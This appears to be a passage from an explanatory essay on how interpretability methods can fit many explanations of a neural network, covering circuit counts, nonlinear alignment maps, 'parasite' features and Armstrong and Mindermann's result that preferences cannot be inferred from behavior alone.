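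They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task alone, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logical operation and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network where each algorithm's steps might occur. They found 159 matches with perfect intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

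A made-up unit shows how one set of activations can fit two interpretations:

```
inputs        0, 0    0, 1    1, 0    1, 1
activation     0.1     0.5     0.5     0.9
```

If a researcher counts any activation above 0.3 as "true", the unit computes "or". If the threshold is 0.7, it computes "and".

The task has only four combinations of inputs, so it is not surprising that many interpretations fit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The researchers also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

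Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network may serve equally well if researchers only want to predict and control it. They compare this to Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of mechanics, which make the same predictions. But Pylyshyn's reply to a similar comparison also applies here, because conflicting claims about the steps inside a network cannot all be right.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in these experiments, because many explanations were about equally simple. The researchers suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise warns against moving from "a circuit that produces this behavior" to "the circuit that produces it". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*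 (2026) objects to treating a match as all or nothing, since explanations can be partly right or incomplete.

### Maps that can match anything

Before swapping part of a hidden layer, researchers usually apply a map that puts the layer's activations into new coordinates. In the task with two pairs, a rotation was enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions any network that does a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly.

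The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Anderson's proof depended on a similar condition, the preservation of internal distinctions. If the activations identify the input, a powerful enough map can in effect recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce activations that make the rest of the network give that output. The match then comes from the map's computation instead of the network's. The other main assumptions are that each layer can lead to every possible output and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

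The researchers showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a small neural network as the map, the researchers reached 100 percent intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

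The map also succeeded on new sentences, so that test did not expose the problem. It failed when the new sentences contained names that were not in its training data. Behavior on new inputs can therefore help to reject a false match, but only if the inputs differ from the training data in the right way.

Restricting the map to rotations gave more believable results. Accuracy then rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this restriction intuitively appealing but admitted they could not formally justify it. Researchers had a similar unresolved dispute about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned.

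Geiger and colleagues accept that a claim about which algorithm a network carries out depends on which maps researchers allow. They see reasons to favor linear maps, which turn activations into weighted sums. Later parts of a network can easily read information in that form, and researchers have found many linear representations in language models. As of 2025, they knew of no language model shown to rely on a nonlinear representation for a step of an algorithm. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do use one, storing a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activations and its identity in the pattern's direction.

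This defense resembles the argument by Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis that connections in the brain determine how later areas read an early visual map. The defense is stronger for artificial networks, because researchers know every connection. Still, several layers can extract information that no single weighted sum can, so the preference for linear maps remains an assumption about how a network stores information.

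### Features that only the experimenter uses

Even a linear map can be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Elsewhere in the same layer, another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose that the gender unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and that the verb is singular when the other value is negative. A researcher replaces these coordinates with their sum and their difference, then swaps only the sum:

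```
                            gender   verb   sum   difference
"man"                         −2      −1    −3       −1
"woman"                        2      −1     1        3
"man" with sum from "woman"    0       1     1       −1
```

The verb value has changed from −1 to 1, so the model now ranks "are" above "is". The gender unit does not affect this ranking, and only the researcher's choice of coordinates connects that unit to the verb. The change still makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

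The researchers found a feature like this in a real language model without adding any units. They then tested the idea that models carry a one when adding, which other researchers had considered plausible. They could not find a carry feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 using rotations, but they could using a slightly more flexible linear map. When they removed the two directions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random directions left it at about 99.1 percent. The model apparently didn't need the supposed carry feature, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

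This continues a dispute from 2024. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention could produce the expected result by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation that uses directions ignored by later layers is not necessarily false and can still predict and control behavior. Sutter and colleagues (2026) answer that combining two causally unrelated directions misrepresents the model. This seems right about gender and verb number, but they admit that it is hard to define in general when two directions are unrelated. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should at least state the assumptions their methods need, including that an intervention does not activate dormant circuits.

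### Inferring goals from choices

A similar problem arises when someone tries to work out what a person or an AI system wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, or policy, π:

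```
p(R) = π
```

Like a representation and its processes, a reward and a planner predict behavior only together. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, all of these pairs fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | Picks what they want most |
| Coffee | Picks what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Picks tea regardless |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. More observation cannot show which reward function is the right one, since their proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. This matters for AI safety because some propose that AI systems learn what people value by watching them. A system that inferred the wrong reward function could pursue outcomes people don't want.

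Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject one in which the planner ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can calculate the behavior from any pair that fits, and a few more lines let it produce a planner that always behaves that way and ignores rewards. The program for this empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits.

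The same reasoning applies to opposite goals. For any planner and reward, a short program can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel and leave behavior the same, as happens in the two-layer network when A multiplies every hidden activation by −1. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes someone who wants tea from someone who wants coffee but always chooses against their own preference.

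The paper also argues that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is informal, and the results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer takes a single character, although that language would already contain the answer.

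Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Assuming that people choose what they want except when they make random errors is too simple, because many human errors are systematic.

Another reply is to look inside the agent, since the proof concerns only behavior. If an AI system gives each option a score and picks the highest, raising the score for coffee should make it pick coffee. That would rule out the explanation that it picks tea whatever the scores are, but the scores could still be described as measuring how bad each option is, with the system choosing the worst. Both descriptions imply the same choices, so the difference hardly matters for predicting the system. It matters a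 great deal for someone trying to help a person, because the helper has to decide which of that person's choices are mistakes.

### Using computing cost and layout

Limits on computation can also narrow the choice. Anderson didn't know which operations the brain performs easily, but AI researchers know the number of layers in a network and the calculations in each. Suppose someone proposes that a 12-layer network rotates a figure in 18 steps, each of which needs its own layer. The network cannot do this in a single pass. But it might carry out several steps in one layer, rotate the figure all at once, or write out intermediate results and read them back. The limit rules out only that combination of representation and process, and only if each step does need its own layer.

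Researchers could also apply these methods to the language models that beat people at the imagery task McCarty and Morales studied. If a probe could read the position of each part of an imagined umbrella from a model's activations, and swapping those positions changed the model's description of the imagined object, that would be good evidence that the model uses a spatial layout. But the model could store that layout as either an array or a list of coordinates.

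Researchers could then disturb only the activations tied to one place in the layout, which should be easier than disrupting one patch of a map in the brain. If the model uses an array, the damage should stay in that place when the figure moves, whereas if it uses a list with a separate entry for each part, the damage should move with the part. As with the brain, a list with an entry for every place would give the same result as the array.
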